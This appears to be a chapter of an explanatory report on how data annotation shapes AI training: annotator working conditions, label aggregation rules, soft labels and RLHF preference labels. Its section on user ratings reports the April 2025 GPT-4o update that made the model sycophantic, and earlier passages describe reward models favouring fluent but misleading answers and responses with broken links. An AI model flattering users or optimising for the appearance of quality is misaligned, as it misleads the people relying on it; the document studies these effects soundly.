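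Teams of non-professionals also work in these ways. The annotators who labeled ableist sentences for Rizvi's dataset worked iteratively, simplifying the categories after discussing them, while the gas station team improvised.

A reviewer can overrule an annotator who knows the subject better. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes an account from a business expert who worked for the platform Outlier and had an answer marked down by a non-expert reviewer. Managers discouraged appeals because reviewing them took too much work. The report also describes a rule change for people who rate the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot. Raters had been encouraged to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 Google told them to rate the parts they understood.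 A good rating of a medical answer, which would previously have meant that a qualified person approved of it, can now mean that someone without medical training found nothing wrong with the parts they could follow.

### Time limits, scores and the risk of losing work

An annotator who stops to ask about an unclear case may earn less. The Sofia company paid its contractors per picture and sometimes per annotation, and many of them found the deadlines hard to meet. Under these terms, even an annotator who cares about accuracy can reasonably decide to guess.

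AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Among the 69% who had target times, more than half felt that these were often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for lack of time. One worker described having five paid minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A label of "no violation" then means that the worker saw none in the parts they had time to watch. Skipping also changes the dataset, because long and difficult items end up with whoever is willing to rush them.

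Quality scores can also move labels toward what reviewers expect. Only 14% of the workers surveyed said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and some never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. One called the projects "subjective but they like to say it is objective". If an annotator thinks a comment is toxic but has noticed that reviewers usually reject that answer, they have good reason to write "not toxic" when their next assignment depends on the score. The label then records the annotator's guess about the reviewer's opinion, much as the gas station team's categories recorded a guess about the client's.

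In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended at some point, most of them without pay. The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), an anonymous first-person account, describes a company that threatened to remove people from projects for low quality or speed scores. The writer's quality was high, but a manager reported that their speed was not, and nobody explained how the company measured it. Instructions changed without warning, and the manager often knew as little about the reasons as the team did. When the company let the manager go, the team lost the person who had explained the instructions to them.

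Highly qualified workers report similar conditions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even professionals who earn up to $150 an hour or more as expendable. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an American magazine report, follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer who took work with the data company Mercor. She wrote model answers to questions chatbot users might ask, along with detailed criteria for a good answer, and other staff reviewed her work. Managers called the company buying the work only "the client" and didn't say what it was for, so she couldn't fit her criteria to its use. The project stopped two days after she started. On her next project she judged, among other things, whether a chatbot had used a suitable tone in conversations that seemed to involve people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English.

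All of this evidence comes from workers who volunteered it. The survey's organisers piloted it with union members, then advertised it on social media and through workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so we can't treat its percentages as estimates for the whole industry. Workers also differ in how much they depend on the work. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that European researchers found only about 8% of data workers relied on it completely as their main source of income. These workers suffered most from poor conditions, and presumably they also have the most to lose by disagreeing with a reviewer.

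These accounts are better evidence of how pressure can affect labels than of how often it does. None of them compares labels made under pressure with labels made without it. A company could make that comparison cheaply by giving some annotators five minutes per item and others as long as they need, or by paying only some of them for the time they spend asking questions. If the labels differed mainly on unclear items, the company's pay rules would have partly determined what it had been treating as the meaning of "toxic".

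## Combining several annotators' labels into one

Teams usually collect several labels for each item, partly to catch careless mistakes, but most training methods require a single label, so teams combine the labels using an aggregation rule. When annotators interpret a concept differently, the rule also determines whose interpretation the final label reflects.

### Majority, any vote and unanimity

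Suppose 30% of a large pool of annotators read "toxic" broadly enough to cover a particular comment, and the other 70% do not. All of them are careful and would give the same answer every time. If the team picks three annotators at random, the chance that the comment is labeled "toxic" depends on the rule for combining their labels.

| Rule | Votes needed for "toxic" | Calculation | Probability |
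|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All three | 0.3³ | 0.027 |
| Majority | At least two | 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ | 0.216 |
| Any vote | At least one | 1 − 0.7³ | 0.657 |

The comment will almost never count as toxic if all the annotators must agree, but it probably will if one vote is enough, even though their opinions are the same in both cases. Either rule can be reasonable. A team whose filter sends comments to a human moderator may want to catch every comment that any annotator objects to, while a team whose filter bans people automatically may want to require unanimity.

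The probability also depends on the number of annotators. With 11 annotators instead of three, it rises to 0.980 under the any-vote rule but falls to 0.078 under majority vote and to almost zero under unanimity. A team that uses the any-vote rule and hires more annotators to improve quality will therefore also broaden its definition of toxicity.

Majority vote treats annotators as equally reliable and independent of each other, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. It also distorts totals. In a dataset of 1,000 comments like the one above, 30% of the individual judgments will be "toxic", but a majority of three will label only about 216 comments toxic, and a majority of a very large panel will label none. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, cite research which found that majority voting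 in general moves estimates away from the population's average, because the votes it discards are not a random selection. They also cite a finding that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white annotators, as one would expect when the larger group usually wins the vote.

### Weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy

A more sophisticated rule gives more weight to annotators who seem more accurate. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the classic version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often each observer made mistakes in patients' medical records when the true answers were not available.

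Their model assumes that each item has one true label, and that each annotator has a fixed probability of giving each answer when the truth is "toxic" and another when it is "not toxic". If annotators 1 to $M$ give an item the labels $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_M$, the probability that its true label is $k$ is

$$\Pr(y = k \mid \ell_1, \dots, \ell_M) \propto \pi_k \prod_{m=1}^{M} A_m(\ell_m, k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $A_m(\ell_m, k)$ is the probability that annotator $m$ answers $\ell_m$ when the true label is $k$.

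Suppose 20% of comments are toxic. Ana says "toxic" for 80% of toxic comments and only 2% of harmless ones. Ben and Cem each say it for 50% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones. Ana calls a comment toxic and the other two don't. The product for "toxic" is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.040, and the product for "not toxic" is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.013. The comment therefore has about a 76% chance of being toxic, even though two of the three annotators didn't call it toxic. Ana's label outweighs theirs because she almost never calls a harmless comment toxic, while Ben and Cem each miss half of all toxic comments.

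Nobody knows these error rates in advance, so an algorithm estimates them in rounds. It can start by provisionally treating the majority votes as the true labels. It then counts how often each annotator disagrees with them, uses those error rates to update which labels are probably true, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied this method to two model annotators, starting from 400 labels made by people and assuming that the models are usually right. There is no majority when two annotators disagree, so the results depend heavily on choices such as the starting labels and this assumption.

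The model also assumes that annotators' answers are independent given an item's true label. This fails when groups of annotators read the concept differently. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments, 100 are toxic on any reading, 100 only on a broad reading, and 800 on none. Seven annotators read "toxic" narrowly, three read it broadly, and all ten apply their reading without mistakes. The model fits these labels best by treating the narrow reading as the truth and giving the other three annotators a false alarm rate of 11% (100 out of 900). If the split is reversed, the model treats the broad reading as the truth, and the narrow readers appear to miss half of all toxic comments.

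A team can look for signs of this in how often annotators raise the same false alarms. If three annotators each wrongly flagged 11% of the 900 comments independently, all three would flag the same comment only about once. Here, all three wrongly flag the same 100 comments. This overlap suggests that the annotators share an interpretation, although they could also share a misunderstanding.

The Dawid–Skene model makes sense when the correct label is a matter of fact, such as whether a patient had a previous operation. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that an objective truth does not always exist, and mention sentiment analysis and artistic evaluation among the doubtful areas. The algorithm will still produce a "true" label for each item and an error rate for each annotator in those areas.

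### Discarding unclear items

To control quality, teams can also drop the items on which annotators disagree, but those items often lie near the boundary of the concept. If the remaining examples are death threats labeled "toxic" and recipes labeled "not toxic", they fit almost any boundary between the two, including one based on swear words.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that remember a user's preferences know when to ignore them. A user may enjoy jokes and emojis in a chat, but a model should leave them out of a letter asking a court clerk for an extension. The team narrowed 49 combinations of recipient and task to 39 by excluding those where people's judgments might depend on culture or relationships, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner. Three annotators, all co-authors, then judged whether each preference suited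 each situation. All three agreed in 94.3% of cases, and the team removed the rest. The removed cases included a distinctive format that some annotators found easier to read and others found inappropriate in formal writing.

The high agreement is poor evidence of how often people agree on what is appropriate, because the team had already looked for clear cases. Unanimity among three people is also weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. If a large population is split 70 to 30 on an item, three people drawn at random will all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and about one in 14 of those unanimous results will be the minority view.

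The filter suits the benchmark's main purpose, which Yoon and colleagues describe as diagnosing failures under stable norms. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have suppressed, and that result is hard to attribute to debatable labels. But the benchmark measures whether a model recognises what is *obviously* inappropriate, so a perfect score would not show that the model could handle the letter to the ex-partner.

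The same kind of filter has a different effect on training data, because the trained model will later have to handle the kinds of cases that were removed. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs of chatbot responses to train reward models, which score responses according to what people prefer. Their annotators prioritized pairs that a language model had marked as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded pairs if they couldn't decide which response was better. In some of the ambiguous pairs, the user had asked a vague question and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words.

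Liu and colleagues were cautious for a practical reason. In early experiments that they did not report in detail, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Their finished models also scored well, and one with 8 billion parameters beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. Discarding undecided pairs was only a small part of their curation, though, so it can't explain much of this result. They also observe that the pairs in several of these benchmarks have a clear winner. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the models handle close calls, which a reward model must still score.

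### Mistakes and defensible differences

A team that uses any of these rules assumes it can do without the outvoted labels or discarded items. Whether it can depends on why the annotators disagreed. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four situations.

| | Annotators agree | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The text has one correct reading | Valid agreement | Error or bias |
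| The text allows several readings | Sample bias, if the annotators are too alike | Valid disagreement |

In an experiment in the Netherlands, repeated in the United States, people judged what position a political statement expressed. Those who knew more about politics were more likely to find a position in sentences that did not explicitly state one. For example, if a party known for opposing immigration says that "we need to talk about immigration", an informed annotator may label the sentence as opposition because many readers would understand it that way, while another may keep to the literal meaning and label it as no position. A team that recruits only political science students might get high agreement and never notice that its question allows both answers.

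Differences that reflect defensible readings and not mistakes are called human label variation. Kappa, as explained earlier, can't tell the two apart.

### Error against a shared truth and against one's own

Chew and colleagues tried to separate them statistically. Their basic equation, introduced earlier, adds the effects of the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable leanings and passing circumstances to a single true label $\mu_j$. To allow for human label variation, they replace that label with

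$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is the difference between annotator *i*'s settled interpretation of item *j* and the shared one. An annotator can still make mistakes, but a mistake now means departing from their own interpretation.

They applied both versions to VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), who used the same data in a competition, give an example in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. The first sentence is "yeah i can believe that" and the second is "I agree with what you said." Two annotators thought the second followed from the first, and two thought it neither followed from nor contradicted the first. Two months after the labeling, the four annotators reviewed all the labels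 and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them, and decided whether each made sense.

This second round let Chew and colleagues define an error in two ways. Under a shared truth, the correct label for an item was the one with the most approvals, and any other label was an error. Under a personal truth, annotators made an error if they later rejected their own label and explanation. The table shows how much the tendency to make errors varied between items and between annotators, as variances on a log-odds scale.

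| Source of variation | Shared truth | Personal truth |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Annotators | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| "Trials" | 0.05 | Not estimated |

The main source of error moves from the items to the annotators when the correct label can differ from person to person. For example, when four annotators split evenly between two labels, at least two of them must be wrong if there is one shared truth, so the item looks difficult. If the truth is personal and all four stand by their answers, nobody is wrong and the item contributes no error.

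The personal definition leaves only how often each annotator rejected their own labels. A typical annotator did so about 7% of the time. The rate would be about 21% for an annotator one standard deviation above average and about 2% for an annotator one below. This difference may reflect careless labeling, strict reviewing or both, and does not directly measure how differently people read the sentences. The estimate also comes from only four people, so one unusually self-critical annotator could account for much of the difference.

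Ambiguity seemed to have opposite effects under the two definitions. The odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous items under a shared truth, but about a third lower under a personal truth. Chew and colleagues suggest that people found their own readings of ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed. That is plausible, but they derived the ambiguity measure from the labels themselves, counting an item as ambiguous if annotators accepted more than one label for it. An annotator who departs from the consensus and stands by their answer helps make the item count as ambiguous, and one who rejects their own answer makes that less likely, so both results are partly built into the measure. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that it shows where disagreement occurs but not what causes it. Features they measured from the text alone, such as sentence length and shared words, explained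 very little.

Their evidence for the effect of temporary circumstances, such as fatigue, is weaker still. The two "trials" were two ways of scoring the same label, one of which took the explanation into account. No annotator labeled an item twice, so the variance of 0.05 is not evidence that an annotator's answers changed from day to day.

Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether a shared or a personal truth suits a task. It models whether one annotator, the judge, approves another's label. If there is a shared truth, most of the variation should come from the items. If truths are personal, more should come from the people who wrote the labels and from pairs who consistently accept or reject each other's reasoning. In VariErr, the variance was 0.94 for items, 0.02 for the people who wrote the labels and 0.23 for pairs. It was highest for judges, at 1.16, meaning that some approved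 labels more readily than others.

They conclude that personal truth describes the task better, mainly because annotators and pairs mattered as well as items. By their own formula, though, the result is mixed, since items mattered about four times as much as pairs and it made almost no difference who had written a label. They do say that most tasks will probably be hybrids, and that two people may agree because they share a shortcut rather than a considered interpretation. Their method of asking annotators to review their own labels later is more persuasive than their conclusion about this dataset because, unlike a vote, it can distinguish labels that annotators meant from labels they gave by mistake.

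### The case for keeping disagreement

Perspectivism is the view that teams should keep annotators' disagreement and use it as information. Fleisig and colleagues argue that the older approach confuses two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. If a comment uses a coded insult that only members of one community recognise, the person who labels it toxic may be right and the average wrong. Disagreement can also come from outside the item being labelled. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which Venezuelan workers appeared to mislabel images because the Spanish translations of some category names covered slightly different objects.

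Fleisig and colleagues support perspectivism but list difficulties with it, of which quality control is the most immediate. Many teams filter out spam by removing annotators who disagree with everyone else, which also removes people with unusual opinions. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators agree with themselves, or mixing in a few items that any attentive person would get right. Unanimous items are better used for this kind of check than as the whole dataset.

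Teams must also decide which disagreements to keep. A picture of a painted bird can reasonably be labeled "bird" or "painting", but not "cat". The limits are harder to set for hate speech, and Fleisig and colleagues complain that perspectivist researchers often leave them unstated. Keeping every label can therefore hide an operationalization decision, just as majority vote does. Collecting more views can also burden minority groups with extra work and expose personal information about them, without necessarily giving them a better system.

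Finally, someone usually has to act on the labels. A site must either remove a comment or leave it up, even if 30% of people find it toxic. Removing comments that more than 50% of people find toxic amounts to a majority vote, while a 10% threshold is closer to removing a comment if any annotator labels it toxic. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" rules, which count everyone equally, to "expert-driven" ones, which may treat experience of abuse as expertise, and ask teams to choose explicitly where in that range their rule falls. Giving each user a personalised model doesn't avoid the choice, because a team must still decide when personalisation is appropriate. A model fitted to a user's beliefs might also repeat misinformation the user already accepts.

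These problems affect how to use the individual labels, but they are not good reasons to discard them. A team that stores every vote can combine the votes later, just as it can merge fine categories. The main exception is the privacy risk, which a team can reduce by publishing vote counts without information about who cast them.

### What training on label distributions gains

A model can also learn from the votes directly. Instead of "not toxic", its target for the comment in the first example would be 30% "toxic" and 70% "not toxic", known as a soft label. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between the target probabilities $p$ and the model's predictions $q$:

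$$H(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

The training loss is lowest when the model's predictions equal the target. If 30% of annotators call a comment toxic, a model does best by predicting 30% when trained on the soft label, but by being certain that the comment is not toxic when trained on the majority label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) shows that, on items that divided annotators, models trained on single labels favoured one answer, while those trained on soft labels reproduced the spread of annotators' answers.

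Keeping the annotators' votes matters more than the format of the target. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a method that gives the model one label per example, drawn at random from the annotators' votes on each pass through the data. The example comment would be labelled "toxic" on about 30% of passes, and on average the model would minimise the same loss as with a soft label.

Soft labels can also improve ordinary accuracy, which counts only whether the model's top answer matches the annotators' most common one. Teams that adopt soft labels often collect new annotations, so it is hard to tell whether a gain comes from the soft labels themselves or from correcting old mistakes. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the two effects by training image models on the original labels, on new majority labels and on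 new soft labels. On a set of ambiguous images, moving from the new majority labels to the soft labels raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points.

The gains are less consistent for language. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels brought models' predictions closer to annotators' judgments on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models also marked more comments as contested than the annotators did. Their AUC for predicting which comments people would disagree about was only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple word-counting method.

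Leonardelli and colleagues' competition tested a wider range of methods on four datasets. Fifteen teams predicted either the distribution of labels or each annotator's label. The table compares the best entry on each dataset with a baseline that always predicted the most common distribution or label from the training data. Lower numbers are better, and only numbers in the same row and task are comparable.

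| Dataset | Distribution: baseline | Distribution: best | Individual labels: baseline | Individual labels: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony, in nine languages | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 3.231 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Inference (VariErr) | 0.595 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The largest improvements came on the paraphrase and inference data, where the same four people labeled everything and explained their answers. The best systems used those explanations, which most datasets don't have. Irony was harder, with 506 annotators and only about five per item. The best score there corresponds to an average error of about 21 percentage points in the predicted share of "ironic" votes, compared with 26 for the baseline. Part of that error is unavoidable. If 30% of the pool would call a reply ironic, the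 share among five random annotators will typically differ from 30% by about 17 points, so even a model that predicted the pool's share exactly would be scored as wrong.

The three best systems overall first predicted each annotator's labels and then combined the predictions into a distribution. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which gave a language model ten examples of each annotator's previous labels. The winning team also found such examples very useful, but found that adding demographic information made almost no difference. This is consistent with the limited predictive value of annotators' backgrounds discussed earlier.

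The competition had no baseline trained on majority votes, so its results show that models can learn something about disagreement, but not how much they gain from soft labels. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so a system could do well by learning the habits of particular annotators. That would be little help to a site whose users have never labeled anything.

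## What "better" means in preference labels for language models

To collect preference labels, chatbot developers show annotators two or more responses to the same request and ask which is better. The label records the choice but usually not the reason. If an annotator picks the longer of two explanations, the label doesn't show whether they found it more complete or merely more impressive.

A toxicity model classifies existing text, but a chatbot trained on preference labels learns to write text with whatever features annotators tended to favor, including ones they never consciously considered.

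### From choices to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to the same request, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which scores each response to predict which ones the contractors would choose. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model so that its responses earned higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

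The scores rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to request $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the annotators' choices. That probability depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

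Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, although nobody decided that length was part of "better". This increase can outweigh a real difference in quality. If annotators would pick the more accurate of two equally long answers 55% of the time, accuracy adds only ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Assuming the two effects add up, a longer, less accurate answer scores about 0.2 higher than a shorter, more accurate one, and the reward model predicts that annotators will pick the longer one 55% of the time.

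The gap would also be 0.41 if 60% of annotators always wanted the longer answer and 40% never did. A single score per response, like a majority vote, cannot show that annotators have different preferences.

The last stage of training can then turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. Ouyang and colleagues' algorithm maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

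Here $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the new and the earlier model give to the response, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, which is $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the earlier model wrote both equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the new model writes the longer one 60% of the time, the same rate at which annotators chose it. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the new model writes the longer one 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it also makes the longer answer more likely. OpenAI added the penalty to keep the model from exploiting the reward model's errors, but its strength also affects how often people who like short answers get one.

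### Two approaches from 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of their preference labels in 2022, and they had decided what "better" meant in different ways. Anthropic's researchers mostly left it to the annotators. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", referring to "helpful" and "harmless". They wanted to test training techniques, not define values, and they thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that are hard to formalise.

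| | Anthropic | OpenAI (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on "better" | Mostly annotators' own intuitions | Detailed written instructions, and a chat room for questions |
| How the team chose annotators | By the quality of their conversations | By a screening test |
| Whose requests they judged | Their own | Mostly customers' |
| Task | Choose one of two responses | Rank four to nine responses |
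| Reported agreement | About 63%, between researchers and crowdworkers | 72.6%, between annotators |

Anthropic did choose whose judgments to use. Early in the project, about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers kept workers who wrote varied and sophisticated messages, guessing that they would also judge responses well, and did not filter them by label quality. The labels therefore roughly recorded what a small group of articulate Americans found helpful.

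The crowdworkers did have some guidance. *Train an AI Assistant to Be Helpful and Honest*, which jareddk posted on a code-sharing site, closely matches the instructions that Bai and colleagues describe. It calls for the most "helpful" and "honest" response, warns that the AI may invent facts and web addresses, and suggests checking them "if you can". It doesn't explain what to do when the more helpful response is less honest.

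For harmlessness, Anthropic reversed the question: crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* of its two responses. This steered the conversation toward increasingly bad behaviour, so crowdworkers were often comparing two bad responses, and the data had fewer examples of a good way to handle a hostile request. Bai and colleagues came to believe this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have annotators choose the better response instead. They also found that a reward model trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at predicting labels for the other.

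OpenAI gave its annotators more guidance but changed it between training and final evaluation. Helpfulness can conflict with truthfulness and harmlessness, as when a user asks for something harmful. In such cases, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Annotators could therefore prefer a response that complied with a dangerous request during training and rate the same response as worse during evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues reported this openly and explained that any other priority in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

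OpenAI also reported that it stopped asking annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", because answering took too much speculation about how customers would use the response. It replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the response contained violent content or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant to give. These questions are easier to answer, but they miss harms they don't specifically cover.

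The agreement figures need careful reading because they measure agreement among different groups of people. When annotators choose between two responses and each wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 63% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.26. The 63% figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were harder than usual. OpenAI's screening test does not seem to explain its higher figure, because a second group of annotators who had not taken the test agreed with each other even more often (77.3%).

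### What annotators reward

Preference labels can capture more than surface impressions. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, even though InstructGPT's annotators had put helpfulness first. Anthropic's larger models also became more truthful on a standard test after RLHF.

Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Clicking the links would have shown that they were broken. To someone who doesn't click, a response with links looks better researched than one without, so the label rewards the appearance of a source.

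Confidence can similarly raise a response's score. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs of responses written by researchers, and it chose the intended response 86% of the time. In three pairs, it strongly preferred a polished but misleading answer to a better response that admitted ignorance. The worst case concerned US presidential elections. The better response apologised for not knowing and suggested using Google, while the other described the Electoral College fluently but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number of votes needed to win.

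This example is limited evidence about annotators, because people wrote the misleading answer and the reward model learned only from text written by language models. The intended answer was also nearly useless. An annotator could reasonably prefer a mostly correct explanation to none, so the example partly shows that "helpful and honest" combines two criteria.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

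In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter users and agree with them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI acknowledged that its rules explicitly discouraged sycophancy and attributed the change to attempts to make better use of user feedback, including an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

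These ratings differ from the labels of paid annotators. Users choose when to rate a response, so the data overrepresent people with strong reactions. They usually see one response instead of two, and they have no guidelines. Most importantly, they rate replies to their own messages. A paid annotator reading a stranger's business plan can notice that the chatbot's praise is undeserved, while the person who wrote the plan may just be pleased. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 were in between, since they were paid and had instructions but also judged replies to their own messages.

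A developer who combines two preference signals has to decide how much weight to give each. Suppose paid annotators prefer a candid reply to a flattering one by 0.4 on the reward scale, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour the flattering reply by 0.6. If the developer adds the users' ratings at half weight, the candid reply scores 0.1 higher, but at full weight the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher. In this example, a weight that looks like an engineering setting determines whether "better" means candid or pleasing.

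OpenAI's explanation shows that a written rule against sycophancy did not prevent it when the reward favoured something else. It doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data, which OpenAI named as one change among others, or that paid annotators would have resisted flattery.

### When principles agree and annotators don't

Preference labels rarely come with reasons, so researchers have tried to infer them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares annotators to judges, who must also apply general principles to particular cases. It calls annotators' latitude in deciding which response is better "alignment discretion". Judges have this latitude too, but they usually give reasons, and a higher court can overrule them.

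The study starts with a list of principles and asks, for each one, which of two responses follows it better, or whether neither does. There are then three possibilities:

- **Consensus.** At least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other.
- **Conflict.** At least one principle favours each response. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" does more to refer the user to an expert.
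- **Indifference.** No principle favours either response.

When the principles conflict, annotators have to decide which one matters more. When none of the principles favors either response, the list gives annotators no guidance. When the principles agree, annotators have no discretion, and Buyl and colleagues describe a label that contradicts this consensus as arbitrary.

They applied this to the harmlessness half of Anthropic's 2022 HH dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness, safety and overall preference. Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so they used 21 that an earlier project had collected for chatbots. GPT-4o judged each pair of responses against each principle. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. The table shows how often different judges contradicted a consensus.

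| Judge | HH | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Three reward models | 21.0–22.9% | 13.1–18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Labels chosen at random would contradict a consensus half the time, so a rate of 28.9% would result if 58% of the labels were random and the rest followed the principles. That share seems high for carelessness alone, and other explanations are at least as likely.

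The main weakness is that the annotators never saw the 21 principles, and the study used a language model to determine what the principles implied. A contradiction may mean that an annotator chose carelessly or cared about something missing from the list, or that GPT-4o assessed the pair incorrectly. GPT-4o's own contradiction rate of under 1% shows only that its choices matched its own assessments of the principles, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. They also concede that deciding whether a response follows even one principle, such as rejecting cruelty, can require discretion.

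The definition of consensus makes this weakness worse, because a single principle is enough to produce one. Suppose two responses are equally harmless and GPT-4o finds one more helpful. If it finds no difference between them on the other 20 principles, the more helpful response has a "consensus" behind it. But the crowdworkers who labeled the HH data had been asked which response was more harmful. Someone who found no difference in harm and picked one at random would contradict the consensus half the time while doing what Anthropic had asked.

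Conflicts between principles are more informative. When two principles supported different responses, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the human label matched each one and used the counts to rank the principles. In the HH data, the highest-ranked principles were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. The lowest-ranked were being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle prevailed in every conflict. The order is reasonable for annotators looking for harm, and it suggests that the labels reflect priorities that nobody wrote down.

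Reward models trained on the labels learned priorities fairly similar to the annotators'. The best match, a version of Llama 3, ordered 14% of the pairs of principles in the HH data differently from the human labels. But language models trained with these reward models came no closer to the annotators' priorities. Llama 3 differed on 69% of the pairs before training and 71% after, and Mistral on 39% before and 44% after. Buyl and colleagues suggest that RLHF may fail to pass on human priorities. However, they tested the language models by having them choose between two existing responses, whereas RLHF had trained them to write new ones, and a model may learn to write what annotators like without learning to recognise it.

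### Writing the principles down

Developers can write down what "better" means instead of leaving it to annotators' intuitions. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a language model's judgments, based on written principles. Anyone can read and dispute these principles, which is impossible with a crowdworker's private idea of harm.

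The list still has to produce a single choice when its principles conflict. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model drew one principle at random for each comparison. If seven of ten principles favour a cautious response and three favour a direct one, the cautious response will win about 70% of the comparisons, which gives it an advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in reward. Adding another principle about caution, even one that rewords an existing principle, would raise the advantage further. The number of principles on each side therefore sets their priority, whether or not the list's writers intended it.

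Improving the list of principles has limits too. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles settles some cases the old list didn't cover, but is also likely to create new conflicts. Making principles more specific reduces conflict but leaves more cases uncovered.

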